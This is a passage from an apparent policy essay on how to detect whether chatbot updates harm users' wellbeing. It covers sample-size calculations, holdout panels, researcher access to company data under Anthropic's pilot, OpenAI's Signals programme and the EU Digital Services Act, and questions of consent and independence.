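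Another difference is that nobody routinely records loneliness, whereas doctors and insurers record a seizure whether or not anyone is studying vaccines. The Sentinel Initiative acknowledges that insurance data miss even fevers, because many people with a fever never see a doctor. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 TreeScan studies, of which only six reported signals for mental or behavioural disorders. A chatbot team could scan medical records for psychiatric admissions, but it would need surveys for most of the outcomes in its battery.

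### How many people would it take?

For an outcome measured in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where d is the effect, z₁ is the cut-off for significance and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detection. For a harm whose frequency rises from p₁ to p₂, it is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The cut-off is 1.96 for a single test and 3.02 with a Bonferroni correction for 20 outcomes.

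| Effect to detect | People per group, one test | People per group, Bonferroni over 20 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 2,990 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 11,950 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 299,000 |
| A harm rising from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| A harm rising from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 448,000 |

A holdout would need about 24,000 users of the chatbot to detect an effect of 0.05 SD on any of 20 outcomes. If 30 per cent of the panel use the chatbot, the panel needs 80,000 members. Adjusting for people's scores before the update would cut this by about half, to 41,000, if those scores correlate at 0.7 with the later ones. A panel of that size would be expensive but not unrealistic, since the Global Flourishing Study is several times larger.

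Surveys cannot detect changes in very rare harms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is admitted to hospital with psychosis each year, and an update doubles the rate. Even with 235,000 people in each group, the team would expect only about 24 cases without the update and 47 with it, and people in hospital are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire. The company has enough users for such a comparison. If it had 20 million and held back 1 per cent from the update, it would expect 20 cases among those held back, and 40 in a group of the same size using the new version. It would have more than a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but only if it knew about the cases. Its logs contain only what people type, so to identify the cases it would need users' permission to link their medical records.

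Averages can hide harms that are not especially rare. Suppose an update makes 1 per cent of users worse off by one standard deviation, enough to push them into the severe range for depression, and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average would move by 0.01 SD, and the team would need 157,000 people per group to detect the change. If 5 per cent of users would have been in the severe range anyway, the update would raise that share to 6 per cent, which the team could detect with about 8,200 people per group. The registered plan should therefore include the share of people with severe scores as well as the averages.

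Choosing subgroups in advance helps in a similar way. If all the harmed users are among the 5 per cent who rely on the chatbot most for emotional support, the average effect in that group is 0.20 SD, and the team could detect it with about 400 of them in each arm. The team must identify these users by their use before the update, because the update may change who relies on the chatbot. Drug regulators also benefit from choosing subgroups in advance, because a TreeScan alert does not show which group is at risk.

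### Who can get the data now?

The FDA gets its records from insurers and other organisations that do not make the drugs, whereas records of chatbot use belong to the company that sells the chatbot. No such company appears to offer outside researchers a panel with linked logs and random holdouts.

In a pilot by Anthropic (2026), research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. The Oxford group found that people were more positive when Claude was warmer. This is an association within conversations, and Claude's warmth could have caused people's positivity or the reverse.

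The pilot could not have supported an outcome-wide study. Each project drew a fresh sample, so researchers could not follow individual users over time. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also warns that the original tests of the tool did not validate Claude's judgments of users' emotional states, and that descriptions of groups of conversations cannot show how common a harm is. METR's sample included conversations from before and after the release of a new model, but there was no randomly chosen holdout. Anthropic found the pilot slow and costly, and has not decided whether it can expand the programme.

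Anthropic is also offering $5 million in grants for independent research on wellbeing, with applications due by 21 September. The grants are for tests of how models behave in difficult conversations, not for studies that follow users. In a similar test of Anthropic's own, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, responded appropriately in 86 per cent of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56 per cent for Opus 4.1. This is a useful check on what users are exposed to, but it does not measure how they fare afterwards.

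OpenAI publishes quarterly statistics on who uses ChatGPT, where and for what kinds of task, through a programme called Signals (OpenAI, 2026). It adds random noise to the figures to protect privacy, and leaves out people who say they are under 18 and people who have opted out of having their data used for training. The listed measures do not include wellbeing, and outsiders cannot link the totals to individual survey answers.

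European law may soon provide another route. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot to come under the law (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The additional duties that come with this designation apply from January 2027. Approved researchers will then be able to request internal data to study risks to society, including risks to mental wellbeing (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). Applicants need to belong to an independent scientific institution and have no commercial ties (UKE, *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*, 2025).

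It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation applies to ChatGPT's information retrieval and not to its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Researchers who want to study companionship need Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading to prevail. Even then, they would get only existing data, which would not include a baseline loneliness score or a holdout that OpenAI never ran.

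### Consent and control

Participants would be agreeing to more than in an ordinary survey, so the team should seek separate permission for the questionnaires, the link to their accounts and the random assignment. People who refuse the link could stay in the panel. Those who agree may be more trusting or less troubled than other users, so the results may not apply to everyone. This selection does not bias the holdout comparison, provided the company randomises people after they agree.

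A long-running panel is also harder to keep private. Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on using a new sample for each study, and the company says it would have to reconsider them if it supported research that follows people over time. An outside body could hold the key that connects accounts to survey answers. The company would send that body minutes of use and version numbers but no conversations, and would never see who had reported being lonely or depressed. The team would need a procedure for helping anyone whose answers suggested immediate danger.

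The company's conflict of interest is harder to remove, because the study cannot run without the company. Anthropic's agreements let its partners publish inconvenient findings and limited its review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew, paid for the analysis, and had the final say over which data to share. A monitoring panel would need stronger protection. The outside body could make the random assignments and analyse the results, and the company could commit in advance to several years of monitoring, so that it couldn't withdraw after the first bad year.

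Someone also has to act on the findings. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes how the FDA followed up reports of heavy uterine bleeding among women taking certain anticoagulants. The agency analyzed health records and found a higher rate of severe bleeding, and the drugs' prescribing information now includes the risk. A university team that found a chatbot was making people lonelier could publish the result but could not require a warning or a change to the product.
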